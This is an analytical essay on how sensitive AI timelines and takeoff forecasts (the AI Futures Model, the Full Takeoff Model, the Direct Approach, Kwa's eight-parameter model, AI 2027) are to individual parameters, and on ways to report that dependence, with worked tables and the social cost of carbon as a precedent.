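A modeller guessed that takeoff took longer because it started later. In the model, compute and the human workforce grow more slowly in later years, so a later takeoff has less new compute. If he was right, any parameter that delayed the automated coder to the same date should lengthen takeoff by the same amount. He tested this by delaying the automated coder in several ways.

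| Settings changed | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Threshold at its maximum, factor 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| Threshold at its maximum, factor 0.95, doubling time 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

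The durations were almost identical for similar start dates. He concluded that these parameters affect takeoff only by changing when it starts.

He later added the qualification that a higher compute requirement for the automated coder also makes the curve for the share of coding tasks automated less steep. AI may therefore be more or less efficient at individual coding tasks when takeoff begins, which could also change how long takeoff lasts. He still guessed that slower compute growth had the larger effect, but said that someone would have to check.

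The test can't separate the two explanations. All the settings in the table act through the compute requirement, so settings that give the same start date also give nearly the same automation curve. To separate the explanations, a modeller could compare factors of 0.90 and 0.99 while keeping the growth rates of compute and the workforce constant throughout. Any remaining difference in takeoff duration could not come from a slowdown in either.

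Whichever explanation is correct, a ranking of parameters by their effect on takeoff duration would include some that don't describe how AI improves after it automates coding. To learn what drives takeoff itself, one would have to compare runs that start on the same date.

### GATE and the Direct Approach

Users of *GATE* can change its parameters within set ranges or choose presets, such as the median, 5th or 95th percentile of each parameter in the published research. The presets show how much the model's results can change, but because they change many parameters together, they don't show which one causes the change. The results are also more extreme than one might expect from the percentiles, because if two parameters are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both are above their 95th percentiles.

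Numerical results are available for Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023), a model that forecasts when AI will transform society but has no takeoff stage. It estimates how much compute a language model needs to write scientific text that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. The estimate comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's training to how well it predicts text.

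Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested two uncertain parameters on the model's website. The first is the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect statistical reasoner. A slower judge is easier to fool, so the AI needs less compute. The second is the length of text over which the AI has to avoid detection. The website's default forecast had a median of 2033.

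| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None (slowdown factor between 6.6 and 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

The compute needed depends on the length of text divided by the slowdown factor, so raising the length has much the same effect as lowering the slowdown factor. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the three changes make the task about 2.4, 10 and 17 times as demanding, and they delay the forecast by 6, 24 and 43 years respectively. These figures are only roughly comparable because the widths of the ranges also changed.

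Changes in the other direction had much smaller effects, and the earliest median was 2025. The model excludes outcomes in which existing training runs would already have been enough, so there was little room for an earlier date. Testing only changes that made the task easier would therefore have made the forecast look fairly insensitive.

Convergence Analysis also replaced the scaling law, from a 2022 DeepMind study, with a new fit that Epoch AI had made from data in one of DeepMind's graphs. This moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 10% to 19%. The test used a separate version of the Direct Approach. Before the change, the two versions' medians were already 21 years apart, about twice the effect of correcting the scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the versions used different values for the two judging parameters and different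 ways of generating the compute requirement.

### Where the rankings agree

In all three models that forecast a date, the date depends heavily on how much effective compute the milestone needs. The Full Takeoff Model has a parameter for this amount. The Direct Approach derives it from the judging parameters and the scaling law, and the AI Futures Model derives it from the time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Model's sensitivity to its time-horizon parameters is therefore consistent with Davidson's ranking, although his model has no time horizons.

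Both models that forecast takeoff duration are sensitive to how much capability AI gains from additional effective compute. This depends on the gap in the Full Takeoff Model and on the improvement in research taste in the AI Futures Model. Both models' forecasts also depend on the productivity of software research, which Tadepalli found to be the main source of uncertainty about an explosion.

The rankings can't be combined into one list, because the models' takeoffs cover different stages. Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, and he expects superintelligence less than a year after that. The AI Futures Model's takeoff starts when AI can do all the coding, which may be near the end of Davidson's. The parameter ranges also come from different people, and a parameter in one model may correspond to several in another.

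| Analysis | Design | Result measured | Most influential parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, importance report | One parameter at a time, conservative to aggressive | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Training requirement, gap, parallel research penalty, software returns |
| Full Takeoff Model, simulation | 10,000 draws, repeated with a lower training requirement | Year of full automation and takeoff duration | No ranking; a lower requirement brings the median date forward by ten years |
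| AI Futures Model, first stage | Basic sensitivity analysis, as summarised by Kwa | Time to automated coder | Doubling-difficulty factor, doubling time, threshold |
| AI Futures Model, second stage | Basic sensitivity analysis, as summarised by Kwa | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Improvement of research taste with effective compute |
| Direct Approach, tested by Convergence Analysis | A few changes to one input at a time | Median date of transformative AI | Slowdown factor, length of text and scaling law all matter; no ranking |
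| Tadepalli | Variance-based, 200,000 draws | Whether an explosion occurs | Growth of software efficiency |

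## Why headline dates and charts hide the dependence

Most readers of a takeoff forecast see a year or a curve of likely arrival dates, but no sensitivity analysis. The year or curve can look the same for forecasts that rest on very different assumptions.

### Pooled distributions

Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities. If AI research speeds itself up, a milestone is equally likely to arrive on any date between the start of 2027 and the start of 2029. If it doesn't, the milestone is equally likely to arrive on any date between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040. The forecaster gives the first possibility a 40% chance and publishes the pooled results of a simulation.

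The median is the date by which half of the runs have arrived. The early branch supplies 40% of all runs, so the other 10% must come from the first sixth of the late branch's runs. A sixth of ten years is 1.7 years, so the median is 2031.7. If the forecaster raises the chance of the early branch to 60%, that branch alone supplies the first half of the runs, and the median drops to 2028.7.

| Chance of early branch | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
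|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2028.0 | 2033.8 | 2038.8 |
| 40% | 2027.5 | 2031.7 | 2038.3 |
| 49% | 2027.4 | 2030.2 | 2038.0 |
| 51% | 2027.4 | 2029.0 | 2038.0 |
| 60% | 2027.3 | 2028.7 | 2037.5 |

Changing a single probability from 40% to 60% moves the median by three years but moves each end of the 80% interval by less than one year. A chart of the pooled dates doesn't show that this one probability caused the change.

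Two forecasters can also reach the same median for different reasons. A second forecaster who gives the early branch only 20% but expects the late branch to end in mid-2034 would also have a median of 2031.7. If 2030 begins without the milestone, the first forecaster's median moves to 2035 and the second's only to 2032.

The time-horizon model for *AI 2027* pooled its results in this way. With Lifland's median parameters, a run with superexponential growth reached the superhuman coder in January 2027, and one with exponential growth reached it in September 2028. The median of all his simulations was August 2027. That date alone does not show that the type of growth could move the result by 20 months.

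The peak of a curve can be even less informative. titotal compared Lifland's simulations, from the other *AI 2027* method, with and without AI's help in research. The peaks were in the same place, but the median was four years later without AI's help.

### Three dates from one forecast

In the invented example with a 40% early branch, each year of that branch has a probability of 20%, and each year of the late branch has 6%. The most likely years are 2027 and 2028, although the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 or later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates usually has a mode (its most likely year) earlier than its median.

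By the time *AI 2027* came out, the year in its title was a mode of this kind. A footnote on its front page, quoted in a forum discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, said that the story depicted "something like our mode" and that the team's medians were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to show what was most likely on the main points, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

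Newspapers misreported the forecasts when the AI Futures Model came out. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the mistakes in the coverage. Several articles compared the group's old mode with a new median, and some implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the default result on the model's website, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's view.

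Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead of the 2028 median makes Kokotajlo's change look a year larger, and ending with Lifland's result makes it look larger still.

A third kind of date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median. This date can differ greatly from the median of all runs. For example, suppose a milestone needs two steps, and each takes 1, 2 or 9 months with equal probability. With both steps at their medians, the total is 4 months. But five of the nine combinations take at least 10 months, so the median total is 10.

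Experts' headline dates depend on the question too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. The answers also changed considerably depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

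Experiments on other topics suggest that adding an interval helps only if readers understand what it represents. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave temperature forecasts with 80% intervals to undergraduates at the University of Washington. About a third of those who saw the interval as a drawing mistook its ends for the day's high and low temperatures, even though a key explained it. Those who read the interval as text made this mistake less often.

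Forecasters may also fear that readers will trust them less if they give a wide range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The experiments used facts such as migration figures, so the results may not hold for AI forecasts. They also did not test whether readers can tell which assumption a forecast depends on.

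### Fixed values and long lists

A parameter fixed at one value, like Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, adds nothing to the spread on a chart. In the superexponential runs for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the reduction per doubling at 10%. By the formula, a reduction of 5% would increase the time to reach Lifland's threshold from 3.1 years to 4.2, and a reduction of 15% would shorten it to 2.3. The published distribution included none of this two-year spread.

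Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* largely defended the forecast but agreed that it should have treated more parameters as uncertain. He thought the mix of curve types was meant to represent uncertainty in general. That might make the overall spread about right, but a reader still could not trace any of it to the 10%.

A claim that a parameter hardly matters can hide a similar problem. Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. To forecast when AI would score 1.5, their estimate for the best human, they fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, the AI would never reach 1.5.

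They had reasons for a high ceiling, since the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0 and some human experts had scored higher. An unrestricted fit put the ceiling near the scores AI had already reached, which neither they nor titotal believed. But the claim that the ceiling made little difference held only for the values they had tried, as they later clarified in the write-up.

Lists and diagrams of a model's inputs usually give each one the same amount of space. titotal noted that the preferred method's diagram of the steps to the superhuman coder was not to scale. Before any speed-up from AI, the time-horizon step took about 18 months at the central estimates, and the six other steps took 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months. A 50% error in the time-horizon step would move the date by 9 months, while the same error in the shortest step would move it by three weeks. The parameters also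 appeared in a figure with about twenty small charts, but it didn't show which of them mattered most.

### Adjustments after the model has run

The date a forecaster publishes may not be the model's output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but his own median was mid-2032. He added the time mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

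He adjusted the model's forecast in the opposite direction for a later milestone, AI that matches top experts. His median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

| Milestone | Model's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | around the end of 2030 | mid-2032 |
| AI that matches top experts | mid-2036 | start of 2035 |
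| Time between the medians | about 5.5 years | about 2.5 years |

His judgement therefore removed about three years from the gap between the two milestones. A sensitivity analysis of the model can't explain that difference.

Kokotajlo moved the model's dates back by one year and widened the distribution in both directions. His listed considerations included private information that readers could not check and that pointed towards somewhat earlier dates.

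These adjustments can still improve a forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's two methods gave August 2027 and December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the models to have flaws. The later corrections moved the first method's result to November 2029, close to his median. Readers can't update such an adjustment themselves, however, because it has no equation. If METR published a shorter doubling time, anyone could recalculate the model's median, but only Lifland would know whether he still wanted to add a year and a half.

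A headline date can stay almost the same even when the calculation behind it changes. When the AI Futures Project added revenue and coding uplift to its methods in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's timelines had become only slightly shorter, while its modelling and evidence had noticeably improved.

### Assumptions in the code

A list of parameters also leaves out how the program connects them. The time-horizon model for *AI 2027* had one parameter for how much AI was already speeding up research (about 1.1 times) and another for how much a superhuman coder would speed it up (8.5 times in Lifland's estimate). The code had to fill in the values between them.

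Lifland meant the excess over 1 to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the speed-up would be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code instead made the whole number grow by a constant factor, which gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Both parameters had the values he intended, so checking the list would not have revealed the bug that made the median nine months too early.

titotal noticed the symptom by running the model backwards. In the result, AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this to the code and corrected it, as they explain in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

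The write-up and the code differed elsewhere too. The write-up showed the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench, but the simulation did not use it. Each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead:

| Source of the date | 80% interval for reaching the RE-Bench target |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

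titotal at first wrote that the write-up had left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the text had been unclear and reworded it. They denied that it had misled anyone about the method, since it gave reasons for departing from the curve and showed a different forecast for each person. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It had survived partly because they were short of time, and they dropped it from the next model.

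The most widely shared chart was not a result of the model either. It showed past time horizons and a rising curve. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. The chart also put the last data point at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models. Lifland told titotal that he had only meant the curve to give a rough idea of the forecast. But Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new METR results on later versions of the chart and presented them as support for the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

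Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised in their reply to titotal and published a new version with real simulation runs. They had also found a bug that kept the original curve from matching even its own caption. They pointed out that the original curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's central run, so comparing the new data with that run would have made the data look like stronger support for short timelines. Even so, readers had been judging the model by a curve it did not produce.

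titotal accused the write-up of misrepresenting parts of the code. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that they could have explained the model much better but rejected that description. Most of the errors were of a kind that a reader could find only by comparing the text with the program.

### The dispute over how people read *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. titotal thought much of this success came from combining a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The story came with five research appendices and simulation code, so a casual reader could assume that the dates followed from solid evidence. titotal did not object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but had seen people base life decisions on this one.

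A commenter in the forum discussion distinguished between a date that well-informed forecasters find plausible and can write down a model to match, and a date that a simple extrapolation of data leads to without their help. The commenter gave some weight to the first kind of evidence and thought that the publicity had suggested the second. Another commenter said that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the appendices had not generated the story in any meaningful sense.

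Kokotajlo disagreed with that description. The team had written the story and the appendices in parallel, and the figures for computing power went straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff models served mostly as checks. If the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible, he said, they would have rewritten the story.

In their reply to titotal, he and Lifland quoted the front page, which called the story a best guess "informed by" trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. The timelines appendix also showed forecasts from Lifland, Jurkovic and a forecasting company side by side. Their medians under the preferred method ranged from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The code was public, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

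However, Lifland acknowledged that the appendix had no prominent warning that many of its parameters were chosen by intuition. He had perhaps thought this was obvious in any such forecast. He also worried that a warning would lead people outside his own community to dismiss the work as useless, but he later added one.

Mowshowitz objected to the standard titotal was applying. A physicist can wait for a well-tested model, but people have to make decisions that depend on AI whether or not one exists. Without an explicit forecast, they rely on a guess that nobody can check line by line. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. Someone who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in effect assuming that it will arrive late.

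The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's critique as proof that claims about AI doom need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that the critique was the review, and had worked. A reader of his essay replied that journals review work before publication, but most people who would ever read *AI 2027* had read it before anyone corrected it.

The corrections support Mowshowitz's case for publishing the model. They moved one of the forecast's medians by more than two years, and nobody could have made them if Lifland had published only an intuition. But they don't answer the complaint about how the forecast was presented. Public code helps only the few people who read it, and titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and examined it only because it became so popular.

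### What readers have time for

The *AI 2027* timelines model had only about 300 lines of code, but titotal's critique of it, which covered one of the five appendices, was almost as long as the write-up. Few readers have a physicist's training in modelling, or the spare time, to examine every forecast they come across in that much detail.

A simpler model is easier to check. In his note for METR, Kwa complained that when a model has as many parameters as the AI Futures Model, readers have to trust whoever set them. titotal similarly objected that a complicated model with little data gives its makers more opportunities to build in the answer they expect. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that if they left out an important influence, they would still have to judge its effect when adjusting the result, and they thought it more transparent to put a number in the model.

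Kwa's model has eight parameters, so readers have fewer numbers to examine, but most still have to take his values on trust. Anyone who wants to account for a shortage of training data or a change in research taste has to adjust his result by hand.

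## Ways to make each parameter's influence visible

Modellers can show what a forecast depends on by using fewer parameters, letting readers change them, or reporting how much each revision moved the predicted date. They can also publish a separate result for each value of the parameter that matters most.

### Fewer parameters

In his note for METR, Kwa replaced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with 8. He used the standard equation for software progress, with research effort divided into labour and compute:

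dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

As before, S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and β measures how much harder improvements become. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research speeds up with more labour and more compute. A second equation gives the share of tasks:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × S / E)

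C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The higher v is, the faster AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows. Kwa gives his range for 1/v because effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for AI to go from 50% of tasks to 73%.

| Parameter | Kwa's value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
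| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030, and gradually less after that |

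Kwa drew the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, in which values near the ends of the range are rare. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, which Kwa gives as the middle of the year in one place and late in the year in another. Setting every parameter to the midpoint of its range gives about September 2032. By 2035, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today.

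He then varied each parameter while drawing the others at random. High values of β and 1/v delayed 99% automation the most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Labour's share of the returns matters little because compute and labour both grow quickly in the model, labour mainly through automation. With the other parameters at their midpoints, moving this share across its whole range changes the date by only about two months.

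Smaller models also have disadvantages. Kwa's, for example, can't forecast takeoff because it leaves out research taste. He spent about 15 hours on it. He wanted to test it on data from before 2026, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for the test to be very informative.

He also concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he took some values from other timelines models and chose a post-2030 compute path that approximates the AI Futures Model's.

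The AI Futures Project has published an even simpler model, which extrapolates coding uplift using three parameters, and a small web app for trying other values. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains where Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months came from. In surveys of Anthropic staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Correcting for an unusually capable model in the second survey raises this to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

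With the other two values unchanged, the simple model predicts an automated coder in May 2027 if the doubling time is 2 months, November 2027 if it is 3.5 months and May 2028 if it is 5 months. Anyone can check these dates with a calculator. The simple model leaves out AI's effect on the pace of research and any slowdown in compute, so its makers still use the full model for their forecasts.

### Interactive models

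Readers who disagree with a modeller's parameter values can try their own if the model is online. Epoch AI built a website for the Full Takeoff Model with a playground that shows graphs and tables for any set of parameters. The site also compares scenarios side by side and describes the model mathematically.

When Davidson's interactive takeoff model launched in 2023, Kokotajlo encouraged readers to change each of the five to ten most important parameters in turn to their own estimate and watch the effect. He lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, and cut the effective FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to two. With these settings, runaway growth in the model began in mid-2028. In Davidson's own simulations, the median date for full automation was 2043.

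Kokotajlo changed the gap because a lower training requirement probably comes with a smaller gap. If he had changed only the requirement, the model would have implied that AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks after a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's.

The AI Futures Model's website now opens with Kokotajlo's parameters because newspapers had mistaken Lifland's results for his. The AI Futures Project explains that, since August 2026, visitors can also choose whether coding uplift, revenue or time horizons determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs. This lets them test a structural choice as easily as a parameter.

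However, people usually move one slider at a time, and the effect they see depends on how the others are set. The table uses Kwa's equations to give the date of 99% automation at the ends and midpoints of his two most influential parameters, with the other parameters at their midpoints. The workforce stops doubling at the start of 2029, and compute growth slows at the start of 2030.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.65 | β = 1 |
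|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 | early 2028 | end of 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 1/v = 2.85 | end of 2029 | September 2032 | start of 2035 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | mid-2032 | late 2037 | late 2041 |

Moving β across its range changes the date by a year and a half if automation is fast and by more than nine years if it is slow. A visitor who tried β only with fast automation would conclude that β hardly matters. A grid like this one shows the interaction, but only for two parameters at a time.

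Sliders also let people combine values that don't belong together. Suppose a reader thinks software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the upper end of the range in the GATE paper, rather than fivefold. Changing only this number in Kwa's model delays 99% automation from September 2032 to spring 2033. But slower progress from the same growth in labour and compute suggests that new ideas are harder to find, so β should rise too. If software efficiency is now growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year, β is about 0.88 and the date moves to late 2034, more than three times the delay from changing software growth alone.

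Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions become unreliable in certain parameter ranges because the program may fail to find the best solution to its equations. It recommends using GATE to study the general dynamics of automation, since the numerical predictions are much less certain. A website that accepts any value should tell visitors when a value is outside the range the modellers tested.

### Explaining a revision

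When a forecast changes, the modellers can state how much of the change came from each cause. The AI Futures Project did this when it replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's superexponential version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The group divided this five-year difference among its causes as follows.

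| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included | 1 year |

About 0.6 of the five years in the first item came from new data, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old parameters predicted. The rest came mostly from changes to the model and its assumptions.

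The two-year item has two causes. First, the new model estimates a smaller speedup of research from AI in the years before a superhuman coder. About half of that reduction came from fixing the bug in the old code, and half from replacing an interpolation method that was too optimistic. Second, the old model left out diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research output, the growth rate of software efficiency would also double permanently. The group admitted it had not realised it was making this assumption.

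Suppose that, in the standard equation for software progress, the returns to research are 1, there is no penalty for parallel work, and software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. If research effort suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at its old rate, software progress speeds up at first but eventually returns to its old pace. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, a lead of about nine months. In the old model, the same doubling of research output would produce eight years' worth of progress in four years, and the lead would keep growing.

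The breakdown shows that the date changed mostly because the forecasters found problems in their own model. A reader who saw only the new date might have attributed the change to slower-than-expected AI progress.

The size of each item in the breakdown can depend on the order in which the modellers make the changes, because the changes interact. The breakdown also applies only to Lifland's parameters. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said that his date had moved from about 2027 to 2029, so the same five-year breakdown can't describe his change.

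In April 2026 the AI Futures Project listed four reasons for moving its dates earlier but did not say how much each contributed. In August it isolated the effect of one change, simulating the training run that a company needs before it can use better software. Charts for Lifland's and Kokotajlo's parameters showed that this change alone made takeoff somewhat slower.

The November 2026 revision required a different method. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. They kept the parameter ranges and selected the runs that matched the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's effect grew more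 slowly in the runs that matched both figures than in most of those that matched only the November figure.

Filtering shows how strongly a forecast depends on an observation. But if fewer than 4% of runs survive, the result comes from parameter combinations that the modellers had considered unlikely, and the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion. They also published dates from several simpler methods, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

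In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one capability graph, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described fast internal progress. He added that when progress is exponential, small changes in acceleration can change dates dramatically.

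Stating the inputs separately also helps people check a forecast years later. Astral Codex Ten could trace the errors in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts to algorithmic progress only because both had published a figure for each input.

### Results for each parameter value

The US government has used another approach to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less future damage counts than damage today. A dollar of damage a century from now counts as less than one cent at a rate of 5% a year, five cents at 3%, and fourteen cents at 2%.

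From 2010, a group of federal agencies therefore published a separate figure for each of several discount rates. The table shows the group's February 2021 estimates and those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from late 2023, in 2020 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Discount rate | Interagency group, 2021 | EPA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | |
| 3% | $51 | |
| 2.5% | $76 | $120 |
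| 2% | | $190 |
| 1.5% | | $340 |

The interagency group also gave a figure of $152 for unusually high damage at the 3% rate. This kept uncertainty about the climate separate from disagreement about the discount rate.

The table also helps readers understand revisions. The central estimate rose from $51 to $190, but the central discount rate also fell from 3% to 2%. At 2.5%, the only rate in both sets, the estimate rose from $76 to $120. New climate and economic modelling therefore explains only part of the increase. The comparison is approximate because the EPA let its discount rates vary over time.

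Publishing the figures this way did not end the political dispute. In 2017 the first Trump administration began using rates of 3% and 7% and counted only damage inside the United States, which lowered the estimated cost to between about $1 and $7. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law requires it. The table's format is still a useful precedent, but federal agencies no longer rely on its figures.

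A takeoff modeller could similarly publish the automated coder's forecast arrival date for several values of the doubling-difficulty factor, since forecasters who agree on the data still disagree about that factor. Unlike a discount rate, which is partly an ethical choice, the factor is a fact that nobody knows yet, so readers also need the modeller's probability for each value. Otherwise they may treat an unlikely value as seriously as a likely one.

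The AI Futures Project already publishes separate results for each forecaster. The August 2026 distributions for the automated coder were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The earliest plausible dates are within five months of each other, while the latest are forty years apart. The table shows this difference, which an average would have hidden, but not which assumptions cause it. Listing the dates by parameter value would show that too.

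### Asking which values would change the answer

Readers often want to know what would have to be true for a milestone to come much later than forecast. A modeller can answer by choosing a later date and working backwards to the parameter values that would produce it.

Kwa looked for the parameter values that would move the median date to 2036. The median moves that far only if 1/v is above 3.6, the value at which effective compute has to grow 37-fold for AI to go from doing 50% of tasks to doing 73%. With β at 0.9, the median is still 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires high values of both parameters, but his range for 1/v extends to 4.2, and his figures suggest that a value near the top would be enough on its own. If the distribution peaks in the middle of his range, about 10% of his draws are above 3.6. David Rein of METR preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would raise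 that share to about 16%.

No single parameter within Kwa's ranges can delay 99% automation past 2040 if the others stay at their midpoints. That would take a 1/v of about 4.8, which means 120-fold growth in effective compute for the same step, or a β above 2. With both parameters at the top of their ranges, the date is late 2041. Kwa's simulation almost never produces that combination because it draws the two independently. If whatever makes ideas hard to find also makes research hard to automate, high values would tend to occur together, and his simulation would understate the chance of a late date.

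Working backwards shows how far a reader would have to depart from the modeller's assumptions, but not how likely that departure is. It is also limited to scenarios that the equations can represent. For example, if automation had a ceiling of 98%, AI would never reach 99%, but none of Kwa's eight parameters can represent such a ceiling.

### A one-page summary

A modeller could put the most useful of this information on one page, next to the headline date. For Kwa's forecast, the page would begin with the result and its conditions.

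| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI automates 99% of AI research |
| Median date | 2032 |
| Conditions | progress does not hit a wall and nobody deliberately slows it |
| Not covered | takeoff after the automation of research |

The next part would list the three most influential parameters. The ranges below are Kwa's, and the dates come from his equations with every other parameter held at its midpoint.

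| Parameter | Range | Source of the range | Date at the low end | Date at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | educated guess | end of 2028 | late 2037 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 | educated guess | end of 2029 | start of 2035 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | educated guess | late 2033 | late 2031 |

The page should also list important inputs that have no range. Kwa, for example, gives only one value for the growth of software efficiency, fivefold a year, although he considers it a key uncertainty. As in the slider example, lowering that value to 2.5-fold would move the date to spring 2033, or to late 2034 if β rises at the same time.

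The last part would cover the structural choices. Kwa compared his with those of the AI Futures Model and said which way they push the forecast.

| Kwa's choice | AI Futures Model | Effect of Kwa's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI never automates all research | AI eventually does all coding | later date |
| No superexponential growth in capability | possible until the automated coder | later date |
| Work on one task can't replace work on another | slight replacement possible | later date |
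| Enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour | it can't | earlier date |
| No separate research taste | a separate skill with its own parameters | later date, and no forecast of takeoff |
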